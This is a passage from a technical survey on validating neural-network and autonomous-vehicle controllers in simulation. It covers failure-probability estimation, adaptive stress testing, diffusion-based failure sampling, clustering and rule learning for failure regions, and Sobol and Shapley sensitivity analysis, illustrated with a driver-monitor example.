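2. One near the predicted edge of a failure region, where the predicted probability is about 0.5, with the same preference.
3. One drawn at random from the operational distribution, restricted to settings where the surrogate predicts failure.

They simulate all three, refit the surrogate and start the next round. The preference for common settings fades over time, so the search eventually reaches unusual ones too. At the end, they apply the surrogate to a fine grid of settings, which costs almost nothing, and estimate

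P_fail ≈ Σ *p*(*x*_i) *g*(*x*_i) / Σ *p*(*x*_i)

where *g* is 1 at grid points predicted to fail and 0 elsewhere.

The main case was a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. The images came from the flight simulator X-Plane, and a run failed if the network missed the runway. The two parameters were the angle of the approach, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The assumed operational distribution centred the angle on 3 degrees and made short distances more common. Of 999 runs, 571 failed, but the estimated failure probability was only 0.0058. The same number of plain random runs would therefore have produced about six failures. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs.

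All three kinds of setting matter. On a test problem with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 runs, choosing only settings near predicted edges gave a 94 per cent error, because the search refined one region and neglected the other. Using all three kinds reduced the error to about 4 per cent.

The runway detector's true failure probability is unknown, so the estimate cannot be checked against it. The estimate comes from the surrogate's predictions, so any pocket of failures that the surrogate missed adds nothing to it. With two parameters and 999 runs, the surrogate is unlikely to have missed a large pocket, but this is much less certain with many parameters. The grid also becomes impractical, since 500 values for each of two parameters make 250,000 points, while 500 values for each of six make more than 10^16.

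### Adaptive stress testing

In many closed-loop tests, the parameters are disturbances that change at every time step, such as sensor noise or the movements of another vehicle. A run with two disturbances at each of 200 steps has 400 parameters, too many for a Gaussian process of this kind. Adaptive stress testing handles such runs by searching for the most likely failure instead of estimating the total probability of failure.

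Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a game for a reinforcement-learning program that controls the disturbances:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed state.
2. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance *x*_t and receives the reward log *p*(*x*_t | *s*_t), where *s*_t is the current state of the simulation. Common disturbances earn more than rare ones.
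3. If the run ends in failure, the program receives a fixed bonus. If not, it pays a penalty equal to the distance by which the system avoided failure.
4. The program adjusts its choices to raise the total reward, and the next run begins.

The probability density of a whole sequence is the product of the densities at each step, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If the bonus is large enough, the most likely sequence that ends in failure therefore has the highest total reward. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 0 gives a reward of −0.92 and an error of 3 gives −5.42, so large errors increase the total reward only if they help cause a failure.

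Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. Several happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. In others, the pilot first flew against the instruction, which real pilots rarely do.

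The 18 per cent is the search's success rate, not the probability of failure, and the team had chosen starting positions likely to lead to a near collision. One failing sequence had a density of 5.3 × 10^−18, which is useful only for comparing it with other sequences and is not its probability.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applies adaptive stress testing to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The network receives a runway image reduced to 8 by 16 brightness values and outputs a rudder command.

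### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A search for the most likely failure tends to find variations on one failure and miss the others. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues instead try to sample from the whole distribution of failures. They use a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The model learns to turn random noise into realistic sequences of disturbances over many small steps, and it takes a desired robustness score as an extra input.

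1. Draw disturbance sequences from *p*(*x*), simulate them and record their scores.
2. Set a threshold so that a fixed share of the sequences, such as the worst half, scores at or below it.
3. Train the diffusion model on the sequences and their scores.
4. Ask the model for sequences with scores between the threshold and the failure level, and simulate them to get their actual scores.
5. Lower the threshold to match the worst share of the new sequences, add them to the data, and retrain the model on those that scored at or below the previous threshold.
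6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

The gradual threshold lets the model learn before it has seen many failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues compared the failures it produced with 1,000 reference failures from very long Monte Carlo runs. On the lunar lander, adaptive stress testing produced failures in 91 per cent of its runs after training, but they resembled only 3 per cent of the reference failures. The diffusion model produced failures in 67 per cent of its runs, and they resembled 88 per cent of the reference failures. However, it used up to 100,000 simulations, far more than many testers can run.

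*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports similar results for sensor noise in a self-driving car. Up to 21 per cent of the diffusion model's samples led to collisions. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures of two kinds and too many of a third, rare kind.

The lander failed in 67 per cent of the samples, but its true failure rate is about 0.00006 per cent. A tester who also wants the probability of failure therefore has to weight the samples or estimate the probability separately.

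### A commercial truck planner

Most of these methods were first tried on simple or academic systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the driving software of a commercial automated truck. The software's planner uses a hierarchy of rules to choose paths, then refines them with quadratic programming, a standard optimisation technique. The paper doesn't describe the planner as a neural network, so its results are only indirect evidence about neural networks.

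In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At every time step, the team shifted the position of that vehicle given to the planner, to imitate the errors of a perception system. The shifts along the road had a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance to the vehicle, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
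|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Each of the two search methods had already used 1,000 training runs. The diffusion figure is based on nine collisions, which is strictly 3.0 per cent. In separate random tests, a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1 per cent of runs and the commercial planner in none.

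The best available evidence of how often the truck would crash comes from the random draws, which put the rate at no more than 0.15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, for this scenario and this noise. The 94.6 and 3.1 per cent figures are not estimates of that rate, and the team didn't convert the runs behind them into one.

A higher log-probability means the noise was more plausible. The diffusion model's failures were far more plausible than those from adaptive stress testing, and about as plausible as ordinary random runs. The comparison is rough because each log-probability is a sum over the time steps up to the collision, so runs that end earlier have fewer terms.

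Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine diffusion-found collisions as physically unavoidable, because stopping in time would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which the truck cannot do. They attributed the other five to the planner. But the planner might have prevented some of the four by braking earlier. The required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, and almost any collision is unavoidable by then.

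The team then looked for common patterns in 300 failures from adaptive stress testing. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data varies most. Grouping the failures along these directions gave three typical noise patterns, and replaying them caused collisions in every scenario the team tried.

The patterns also contained noise that the collisions didn't need. Shifting the perceived vehicle to the left was necessary for a crash, but the search had also learned to shift it to the right beforehand. An engineer who took the whole pattern as the explanation would look for a rightward error that has nothing to do with the crash. Replaying a pattern shows that it is enough to cause a collision, but not which parts of it are necessary.

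Warner and colleagues did not examine the sim-to-real gap. They chose the noise as an upper limit that a perception system should stay within, and argue that a better sensor should make the truck at least as safe as in the simulation. But their log-probabilities add up a separate term for each time step, which treats errors at different times as independent. Real perception errors often persist, for example when a tracker places a vehicle half a metre too far left for a whole second. Such an error could be much more common in reality than under the assumed noise, even if it never exceeded the limit.

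### The assumed distribution

Every failure probability depends on *p*(*x*), and testers obtain it in different ways. Corso and colleagues mention expert knowledge and recorded data. Lee and colleagues used a model of aircraft movements learned from radar records of all US airspace. Warner and colleagues started from a requirement. Moss and colleagues chose simple curves for the approach angle and distance, and warn that their estimate depends largely on this choice.

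The choice of distribution matters more for rarer failures. Suppose a system fails when a sensor error exceeds 5 metres, and the tester assumes the error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The failure probability is then about 2.9 in ten million. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 metres, the probability is about 150 in ten million, more than 50 times as high. Running more simulations with the wrong distribution would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

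A tester who wants to compare the estimate with an acceptance threshold should therefore calculate it under several plausible distributions. With importance sampling, the tester can reuse the stored runs and change only their weights, provided the proposal distribution covered the settings that the new distribution makes common.

Even an exact failure probability doesn't identify a cause. Under uniform draws, the driver monitor's failure probability is 0.1 with or without the script that copies the lamp angle into the background brightness. But every failure has a bright background when the script is used, compared with only half when it isn't.

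## Turning failing runs into a described region

A search or sampling run produces a long list of parameter vectors, each marked pass or fail. An engineer who has to fix the network or warn its users needs a much shorter description, such as "head turn above 0.8 and lamp angle above 0.5". A readable condition like this is called a failure rule. It implies that the network fails more often inside the region it describes than outside it, so the evidence for it must include passing runs as well as failing ones. If every failing run had a lamp angle above 0.5 but nearly every passing run did too, the lamp angle would be little help in predicting where the network fails.

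To describe the region where a network fails, testers group similar failures, map them, trace the boundary between passes and failures, or train a program to write a rule that defines the region. They often combine these methods.

### Grouping failures by heatmap

Real photographs come without simulator parameters, so a tester has to compare the images themselves. *HUDD* (2022) describes a tool that uses heatmaps to compare what the network relied on in each image. A heatmap is a grid of numbers showing how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the output. HUDD computes heatmaps by starting at the output and working backwards, dividing the credit among the neurons in each layer.

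Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, give the distance between two failing images *a* and *b* as

d(*a*, *b*) = √( Σ (H_a[*i*, *j*] − H_b[*i*, *j*])² )

where H_a[*i*, *j*] is the number in row *i* and column *j* of the heatmap for image *a*. HUDD starts with each failing image in its own cluster and keeps merging similar clusters. It picks the number of clusters at which adding more would no longer make them much tighter. It does this for every layer of the network and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. Engineers then watch each cluster as an animation, at about 100 images a minute, and work out what the images have in common. For a network that checks car seats, a cluster might consist of child seats with a bag in them.

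Such a cluster contains only failures, so the network may still handle most child seats with bags correctly. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) makes the related point that nothing in an earlier study's method of clustering heatmaps makes a low-performing cluster emerge. A cluster therefore suggests where a failure region might be, but the tester still has to measure the failure rate on new images of that kind.

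### Maps over readable features

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) places test inputs on a map whose axes are features people can understand. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the axes might be the boldness of the stroke and the number and size of its gaps. Each cell holds the worst input found so far with those feature values (the one with the lowest robustness score).

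1. Place a varied set of starting inputs on the map.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and slightly alter its input.
3. Run the network on the new input and compute its features and score.
4. Store the new input if its cell is empty or holds an input with a higher score.
5. Return to step 2 until the time runs out.

Picking cells at random keeps the search from concentrating on one part of the map. The search found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of digit features.

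To define the features, three members of the team labelled digit images for boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. The team then looked for formulas that matched the labels. They dropped smoothness because the best formula they found for it had a correlation of only 0.05 with the labels.

To find regions where failure is likely, they computed the share of generated inputs in each cell that failed. They highlighted a cell if this share was above 80 per cent and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65 per cent. With a 95 per cent interval, 18 failures out of 20 would be enough, but nine out of ten would not, because the interval starts at about 60 per cent. On one map, thin fives that leaned to the left were very likely to fail.

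These shares probably overstate the risk. The search made new inputs by altering ones that had already failed or come close, so a cell's share does not describe typical fives with that boldness and tilt. The confidence interval also assumes independent draws, but many of the inputs have a common parent.

Whether a map shows a clear failure region also depends on its features. For a simulated car that had to stay in its lane, the maps with clear failure regions all used the car's average position in the lane. Failure was defined as leaving the lane, so this feature is close to a measure of failure itself. A map that used only the number of turns and the sharpest bend showed no clear failure region. Of these features, a tester can set only the number of turns and the sharpest bend before the run.

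### Tracing the boundary

In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) concentrates simulations around the task settings where success turns into failure. A simulated robot arm picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere. The task has eight parameters, including the object's friction, mass and size, and the number of obstacles.

Kim first ran 10,000 simulations spread evenly over the parameter space, of which 33.3 per cent succeeded. The next step was to divide the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and keep the bins with a success rate between 30 and 70 per cent. A further 10,000 simulations within the kept ranges had a success rate of 63.9 per cent. Kim then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to all 20,000 runs. With P as the probability of success, μ as friction and *m* as mass in kilograms, the result was

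log(P / (1 − P)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419*m* − 1.400μ*m*

Setting P to 0.5 makes the left side zero and gives the boundary:

μ\* = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*)

An object of 0.1 kg needs a friction of at least 0.43 for an even chance of success, and an object of 1 kg needs 0.82. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for 1 kg, which doesn't match the equation.)

The equation describes a scripted controller, not a neural network. Kim also tested seven neural networks on a separate set of 68 scenarios, but they failed every one, so there was no boundary between passing and failing to map.

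The curve also depends on how Kim chose the runs, because the success rate at a given friction and mass is an average over the other six parameters. The second batch drew some of those six from narrower ranges and always included at least one obstacle.

Looking at one parameter at a time can also miss part of a boundary. In the driver-monitoring example, the two highest head-turn bins have a success rate of 50 per cent, so the method would keep them. The lamp bins have success rates of 100 or 80 per cent and the brightness bins 90 per cent, so it would keep none of them and use hand-chosen ranges for lamp angle and brightness instead. Every run in the second batch would then have a head turn above 0.8. These runs could locate the edge at a lamp angle of 0.5 precisely, but would give no new information about the edge at a head turn of 0.8.

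### Learning a rule

A rule learner takes runs marked pass or fail and looks for conditions on the parameters that separate them. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, use decision trees with at most three levels, because people can keep only a few conditions in mind at once. They judge each rule by two numbers:

- Error rate: the share of runs inside the region that fail.
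- Error coverage: the share of all failures that lie inside the region.

Under uniform draws, three possible rules for the driver monitor compare as follows.

| Rule | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Head turn above 0.8 | 50% | 100% |
| Head turn above 0.8 and lamp angle above 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Head turn above 0.8, lamp angle above 0.5 and brightness above 0.7 | 100% | 30% |

The last rule has a perfect error rate but misses most of the failures.

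Singla and colleagues applied their method to a widely used image classifier. The classifier misclassified 31 per cent of purse images overall, but 42 per cent of those that scored low on a feature that seemed to represent a buckle. These low-scoring images made up 64 per cent of the misclassified purse images. The team describes such findings as correlations and leaves engineers to decide what kind of mistake the network is making.

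### From real photographs to simulator settings

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, by Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), presents SEDE, the most complete attempt to turn real failures into rules about simulator parameters. They worked with IEE Sensing, a company that develops sensors for car interiors. Two of their networks sorted head positions into nine classes, and a third located 27 points on the face. All three were trained first on simulated images and then on real photographs.

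Nobody records the exact lamp angle when taking a real photograph, so a rule learner cannot work on the photographs directly. SEDE recreates the failures in the simulator:

1. HUDD sorts the failing photographs into clusters.
2. For each cluster, a genetic search generates simulated faces whose heatmaps fall inside the cluster. A heatmap counts as inside if it is no further from that of the cluster's central photograph than the most distant photograph in the cluster. The search also favours faces whose parameter values differ from one another.
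3. A second search, using a modified NSGA-II, looks near each of these faces for one that is still in the cluster and makes the network fail.
4. A third search looks for a passing face as close as possible to each failing one.
5. A rule learner called PART finds conditions that separate the failing faces from the passing ones.

PART builds part of a decision tree, turns the branch that covers the most runs into a rule, sets those runs aside and repeats the process on the rest. A rule might be "head turned by more than 60 degrees and lamp angle above 45 degrees".

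Close pairs of passing and failing faces help locate the boundary. Suppose the driver monitor fails at a head turn of 0.9 and a lamp angle of 0.52. If it passes at the same head turn and a lamp angle of 0.48, the boundary lies between lamp angles of 0.48 and 0.52. A pass at a head turn of 0.3 and a lamp angle of 0.2 gives little information about where the boundary is.

But comparing close pairs doesn't reveal the conditions that both members share. If every failing face and its passing neighbour have a head turn above 0.8, head turn doesn't separate them, and PART will include only the lamp. Fahmy and colleagues therefore add a range for every parameter that PART left out, from the lowest to the highest value among the failing faces. For the driver monitor, this might add the necessary range "head turn between 0.81 and 0.98" along with an unnecessary one, "brightness between 0.05 and 0.93".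 SEDE doesn't test whether an added range matters.

### Testing the rules on fresh images

For each rule, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new images using random parameter values that satisfied the rule. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on 500 random simulated images.

| Network | Simulator parameters | Rules tested | Accuracy on random images | Accuracy inside the rules |
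|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head position, simpler simulator | 13 | 7 | 87.0% | 6.2–79.8% |
| Head position, more detailed simulator | 23 | 10 | 85.2% | 34.0–66.6% |
| Facial points | 13 | 9 | 43.2% | 2.0–39.2% |

The difference was statistically significant for 25 of the 26 clusters. This is good evidence that the rules describe real regions of the simulator's parameter space, because the 500 images were sampled separately from the ones that produced the rule.

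However, the rules vary widely in strength. For the two head-position networks, only 6 of the 17 rules mark a region where the network gets most images wrong. In the region marked by the weakest rule, the network was still right on about four images out of five.

The results for the facial-points network are harder to interpret because it was right on 80 per cent of real photographs but only 43.2 per cent of random simulated images. Some of the failures inside its rules may come from a general difficulty with simulated faces. Its simulated images also resembled the real failures least. They were on average 25 per cent closer to the centre of their cluster than random failing images were, compared with 81 and 55 per cent for the other two networks. However, retraining on images from the rules improved all three networks on real photographs, which suggests that the rules captured something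 relevant to real images.

The 26 clusters are the ones that the simulator could reproduce, out of 31 that HUDD found. For four of the others, the search never produced a simulated face that belonged to the cluster. For the fifth, it produced faces but none that made the network fail. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that jewellery caused the original failures in that cluster. The simulator cannot draw jewellery, so the search could not have produced a rule that included it.

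All the real photographs used to test the head-position networks showed the same person, so some clusters may reflect that person's face.

### Better clusters since SEDE

Later work by the same group has mostly improved the clustering. HUDD requires engineers to modify the network to produce heatmaps. SAFE (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) avoids this by using a separate network, already trained on general photographs, to turn each failing image into a list of features. It then looks for dense groups of similar images.

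Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 pipelines, each combining these steps in a different way. To test them, the team needed failures with known causes, so they took images that a network had classified correctly and altered them until it failed. For example, they drew masks, sunglasses or a hand over faces, or made images darker or blurrier. The network had classified the original images correctly, so the alterations caused the failures.

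With the best pipelines, an average of 94.3 per cent of the images in a cluster shared one cause, and the clusters captured 96.7 per cent of the causes. The pipelines also worked well for causes that accounted for fewer than 10 per cent of the failures. Natural failures may be harder to separate, because a shadow across a nose is less distinctive than a drawn-on mask. The team could not run the same test on natural failures because nobody knows all their causes.

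Attaoui and Pastore (2025) offer 36 pipelines in a single tool, *ClusterXplain*, and report that it identifies failure scenarios with high accuracy. SAFE and ClusterXplain both produce groups of images rather than conditions on simulator parameters, so an engineer still has to recognise what the images in a group have in common. Attaoui and colleagues cite a user study from their earlier work in which five random images per group were enough for this. They mention combining the best pipeline with SEDE as possible future work.

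### How a guided search misleads a rule learner

Even with better clusters, a genetic search can still make an irrelevant setting look like a cause, as happened with dark backgrounds in the earlier example. Fahmy and colleagues made their first search favour variety partly to avoid accidental similarities, such as a shared eye colour, but it did not always produce much variety. On their measure, average diversity reached 0.151 and 0.211 for two of the networks but only 0.014 for the third.

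Suppose a genetic search on the driver monitor finds its first failure at a brightness of 0.85, and most later failures descend from it. The final archive contains 100 failures and 300 passes. Brightness is above 0.7 in 90 per cent of the failures and 30 per cent of the passes. All the passes are near-misses that meet only one of the two real conditions for failure. Half have a large head turn with a low lamp, and half have a high lamp with a small head turn.

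A decision tree first splits the runs on the condition that best predicts whether a run passes or fails. A common measure of this is information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome, in bits.

| Condition | Failures that meet it | Passes that meet it | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness above 0.7 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 300 | 0.215 |
| Head turn above 0.8 | 100 of 100 | 150 of 300 | 0.204 |
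| Lamp angle above 0.5 | 100 of 100 | 150 of 300 | 0.204 |

The tree splits on brightness first and then on the other two variables, giving the rule "brightness above 0.7, head turn above 0.8 and lamp angle above 0.5". In the archive, this rule looks excellent, with an error rate of 100 per cent and an error coverage of 90 per cent. The tree also has a branch for the ten failures with lower brightness, but a tool that reports only rules with high coverage would leave it out.

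Half of the archived runs with brightness above 0.7 fail, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the others. In a fresh sample, the failure rate is 10 per cent both above and below 0.7. The association between brightness and failure comes entirely from the search, and running the same search for longer could add more descendants of the same parent.

One of the rule's three clauses is irrelevant, but testing the rule as Fahmy and colleagues did would not expose the error. If the tester drew 500 new runs that satisfy the rule, all of them would fail, compared with about 10 per cent of random runs.

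### Dropping one clause at a time

To find the irrelevant clause, the tester can remove one clause at a time and draw a new sample from the resulting wider region. The parameter in the removed clause then varies over its full range, while the others stay within the rule's limits.

| Region sampled | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Full rule | 100% |
| Without the brightness clause | 100% |
| Without the lamp clause | 50% |
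| Without the head-turn clause | 20% |

Removing the brightness clause doesn't change the failure rate, so the tester can delete it. Removing either of the other clauses lowers the rate sharply. If the tester draws the parameters independently, this drop is a causal effect in this simulator for runs that satisfy the remaining clauses.

This test is weak when a clause excludes only a small part of the range. For example, if a network fails whenever the lamp angle is above 0.05, removing that clause lowers the failure rate only from 100 to 95 per cent. A more sensitive version of the test samples only the values that the clause excludes. Here those are lamp angles of 0.05 or less, where the failure rate is zero.

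The same approach can check a threshold. If a rule puts the lamp's threshold at 0.6 when the true threshold is 0.5, testing the rule without that clause will still show that the clause is needed, because the lamp does matter. But runs with lamp angles between 0.5 and 0.6 will all fail, which shows that the rule's threshold is too high.

The tester should delete one clause at a time and test again after each deletion. Suppose a different network fails when either the head turn is above 0.8 or the lamp angle is above 0.5, and the rule lists both conditions. Removing either clause leaves the failure rate at 100 per cent, because the other is enough to cause failure, but removing both lowers it to 60 per cent. A tester who deleted both because each had seemed unnecessary would remove the two conditions that explain the failures.

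Detecting a small effect takes many runs. With 500 runs in each region and failure rates near 50 per cent, chance alone can produce a difference of about six percentage points, so the test can miss a clause whose effect is smaller than that.

The test would be feasible for SEDE. Its rules constrain every parameter, so a complete check of one rule needs 13 extra samples in the simpler simulator or 23 in the more detailed one. With 500 images per sample, at 20 seconds per image in the simpler simulator and 100 seconds in the more detailed one, the check would take about 36 or 320 hours. The three searches for a cluster already took about 80 or 400 hours.

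## Sensitivity analysis: which parameters matter

Sensitivity analysis scores every simulator parameter by how much it changes the result, whereas dropping clauses from a rule one at a time tests only the parameters in that rule. Engineers use the scores to decide which parameters to study closely and which to hold fixed.

### Changing one parameter at a time

The simplest method is to pick a baseline setting and vary one parameter at a time. It needs as few as *n* + 1 runs for *n* parameters, but it misses interactions between them.

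Suppose the baseline for the driver monitor has a head turn of 0.5, a lamp angle of 0.3 and a brightness of 0.5. Sweeping the head turn from 0 to 1 causes no failure because the lamp angle is too low, and sweeping the lamp angle causes none because the head turn is too small. The tester would conclude that none of the parameters matters. With a randomly chosen baseline, this happens 40 per cent of the time. The sweeps show only the effect of the head turn at another 40 per cent of baselines, and only the effect of the lamp angle at 10 per cent. They show both effects at the remaining 10 per cent, where the network already fails.

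Varying one setting at a time can also suggest effects that don't exist. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (Le Maitre and Prorok, 2020) used this method in simulated motorway traffic where automated cars differed in 11 control settings, such as target speed. It found a strong effect of differences in target speed and weak effects of three other settings. A more thorough analysis of 36,000 points confirmed only the effect of target speed differences. The first analysis had tested 11 settings against three measures of traffic quality at the 5 per cent significance level, so chance would produce one or two false alarms on average.

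### Morris screening

The Morris method repeats the one-at-a-time comparison from many random starting points. For a result *f*, a starting point *x* and a step of size Δ in parameter *i*, the elementary effect is

EE_i = [*f*(*x* with *x*_i raised by Δ) − *f*(*x*)] / Δ

*A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) describes two summaries of these effects. The average of their absolute values, μ\*, is high for an influential parameter. Their standard deviation, σ, is high if the effect varies across the parameter space, either because the parameter interacts with others or because its own effect is nonlinear.

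To save runs, the tester follows a path that changes each parameter once, so each run ends one step and begins the next. With *k* parameters, *r* paths take *r*(*k* + 1) runs. *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) uses the method because it takes so few runs.

For the driver monitor, *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and each parameter takes the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with a step of 2/3. Raising the head turn from 1/3 to 1 causes a failure if the lamp is at 2/3 or 1, and the elementary effect is then 1/(2/3) = 1.5. A quarter of head-turn steps have an elementary effect of 1.5 and the rest have an effect of 0, so μ\* is 0.375 and σ is 0.65. The lamp has the same μ\* and σ, and both are zero for brightness.

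The tester can therefore set brightness aside, but the other two parameters tie on this coarse grid. Ten paths take only 40 runs, and there is about a 6 per cent chance that none shows an effect of the lamp. If failures were much rarer, nearly every step would show no change, and the robustness score would be a better choice of *f*. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) presents Morris screening as a common first step before an analysis that needs more computation.

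### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of the result among the parameters and their interactions. Let Y be 1 for a failing run and 0 for a passing one. If the failure probability is *p*, the variance of Y is *p*(1 − *p*), which for the driver monitor is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Each parameter has two indices:

First-order: S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Total: T_i = E[Var(Y | all parameters except X_i)] / Var(Y)

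The first-order index measures how much the failure rate varies with X_i when the other parameters are averaged out. The total index measures how much variance remains, on average, once all the other parameters are fixed. The total index minus the first-order index is the share of the variance due to interactions between X_i and the other parameters.

For the driver monitor, the calculation goes as follows:

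1. The failure rate is 0.5 for the fifth of runs with a head turn above 0.8, and zero for the rest. Its variance is 0.2 × 0.5² − 0.1² = 0.04.
2. The failure rate is 0.2 for the half of runs with a lamp angle above 0.5, and zero for the rest. Its variance is 0.5 × 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.01.
3. Brightness doesn't change the failure rate, so the remaining 0.09 − 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.04 belongs to the interaction of head turn and lamp.

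| Parameter | First-order index | Share in the interaction | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head turn | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Lamp angle | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Background brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

The total index is also proportional to how often the outcome changes when one parameter of a random run is redrawn and the others are kept the same. Redrawing the head turn changes the outcome 16 per cent of the time, and redrawing the lamp angle changes it 10 per cent of the time. Dividing these rates by 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.18 gives the total indices, 0.89 and 0.56.

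A parameter with a first-order index of zero can still be a cause. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of a result that is the product of two independent quantities, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. A driver-monitoring network would behave the same way if it failed whenever the lamp was on the side to which the head turns. The failure rate would be 50 per cent for either lamp position, so the lamp's first-order index would be zero. But moving the lamp to the other side would always change the outcome, so its total index would be 1. The total index is therefore the one to use when deciding which parameters to discard.

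### How the chosen ranges change the ranking

The indices depend on the ranges from which the tester draws the parameters. In this table, only the range of head turn changes.

| Range of head turn | Failure rate | Head turn: first-order, total | Lamp angle: first-order, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10% | 0.44, 0.89 | 0.11, 0.56 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 25% | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 33% | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.75 |
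| 0.8 to 1 | 50% | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The network is the same in every row, but the most important parameter changes from head turn to lamp angle. In the last row, head turn scores zero, although every failure still requires a large head turn. The ranking therefore depends on both the network and the parameter ranges. A tester who wants the ranking to reflect real use should draw the parameters from the operational distribution.

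### Indices for failures

Reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis concerns failures, whereas most sensitivity analysis concerns the average behaviour of an output. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, illustrate the difference with a river behind a dyke. Ordinary analysis identifies which inputs influence the water level, target sensitivity analysis identifies which influence whether a flood occurs, and conditional sensitivity analysis considers only the floods and identifies which inputs influence their severity. The indices calculated above for the driver monitor are target indices, because Y records only whether a run failed.

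The two kinds of output can give very different sensitivity indices. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the sum of three independent, normally distributed inputs. The sum has no interactions, and each input explains a third of its variance. If a failure occurs when the sum exceeds a threshold, the first-order indices for failure add up to about 0.65 when half of all runs fail, but only about 0.05 when one run in a thousand fails. Interactions account for the rest. Rare failures usually need several unfavourable values at once, so we can learn little about them from first-order indices alone.

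A tester can compute first-order target indices from failing runs alone. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* gives the formula

S_i = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × Var( *f*(X_i | failure) / *f*(X_i) )

where *f*(X_i) is the density of the parameter over all runs and *f*(X_i | failure) is its density among failures. In the driver-monitoring example, every failure has a head turn in the top fifth of the range, so the ratio is 5 there and 0 elsewhere. Its variance is 4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.44, as before.

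This works only if the failing runs follow the failure distribution. In the genetic-search archive described earlier, 90 per cent of the failures had a brightness above 0.7. Putting that share into the formula gives brightness an index of 0.19, higher than the lamp's 0.11, although brightness has no effect.

Another approach is to change the distribution of one input and see how the failure probability changes. If the share of head turns above 0.8 rises from 20 to 25 per cent, the driver monitor's failure probability rises from 0.1 to 0.125. The same five-point rise in the share of lamp angles above 0.5 increases it only to 0.11. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) bases its indices on such changes and computes them from the runs already used to estimate the failure probability. Unlike a Sobol index, this comparison also shows whether a change makes failures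 more or less likely.

### Parameters that depend on each other

All the Sobol calculations so far assume that the tester draws the parameters independently. Suppose the scene script copies the lamp angle into the background brightness, as in the earlier example of confounding. Brightness then has a first-order index of 0.11, the same as the lamp's, even though it is irrelevant. The lamp angle is a real cause, but its total index falls from 0.56 to zero, because brightness determines the lamp angle and no variance remains once brightness and head turn are fixed.

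*An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (Hart, 2018) shows that other ways of extending Sobol indices to dependent inputs can produce negative indices, which can't be read as shares of variance. In a simple case with two inputs whose correlation is 0.5, the indices are 0.75, 0.75 and −0.5.

Shapley effects avoid negative shares. They come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its members. Let *v*(A) be the share of variance that a group of parameters A explains, Var(E[Y | X_A]) / Var(Y). The tester adds the parameters to the group one at a time, notes how much *v* rises when each one joins, and averages over all *d*! possible orders:

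Sh_i = (1/*d*!) × Σ over all orders of [*v*(A and *i*) − *v*(A)]

where A is the group just before *i* joins. The effects are never negative and always add up to 1.

| Parameter | Shapley effect, independent draws | Shapley effect, brightness copied from lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Head turn | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Lamp angle | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Background brightness | 0 | 0.13 |

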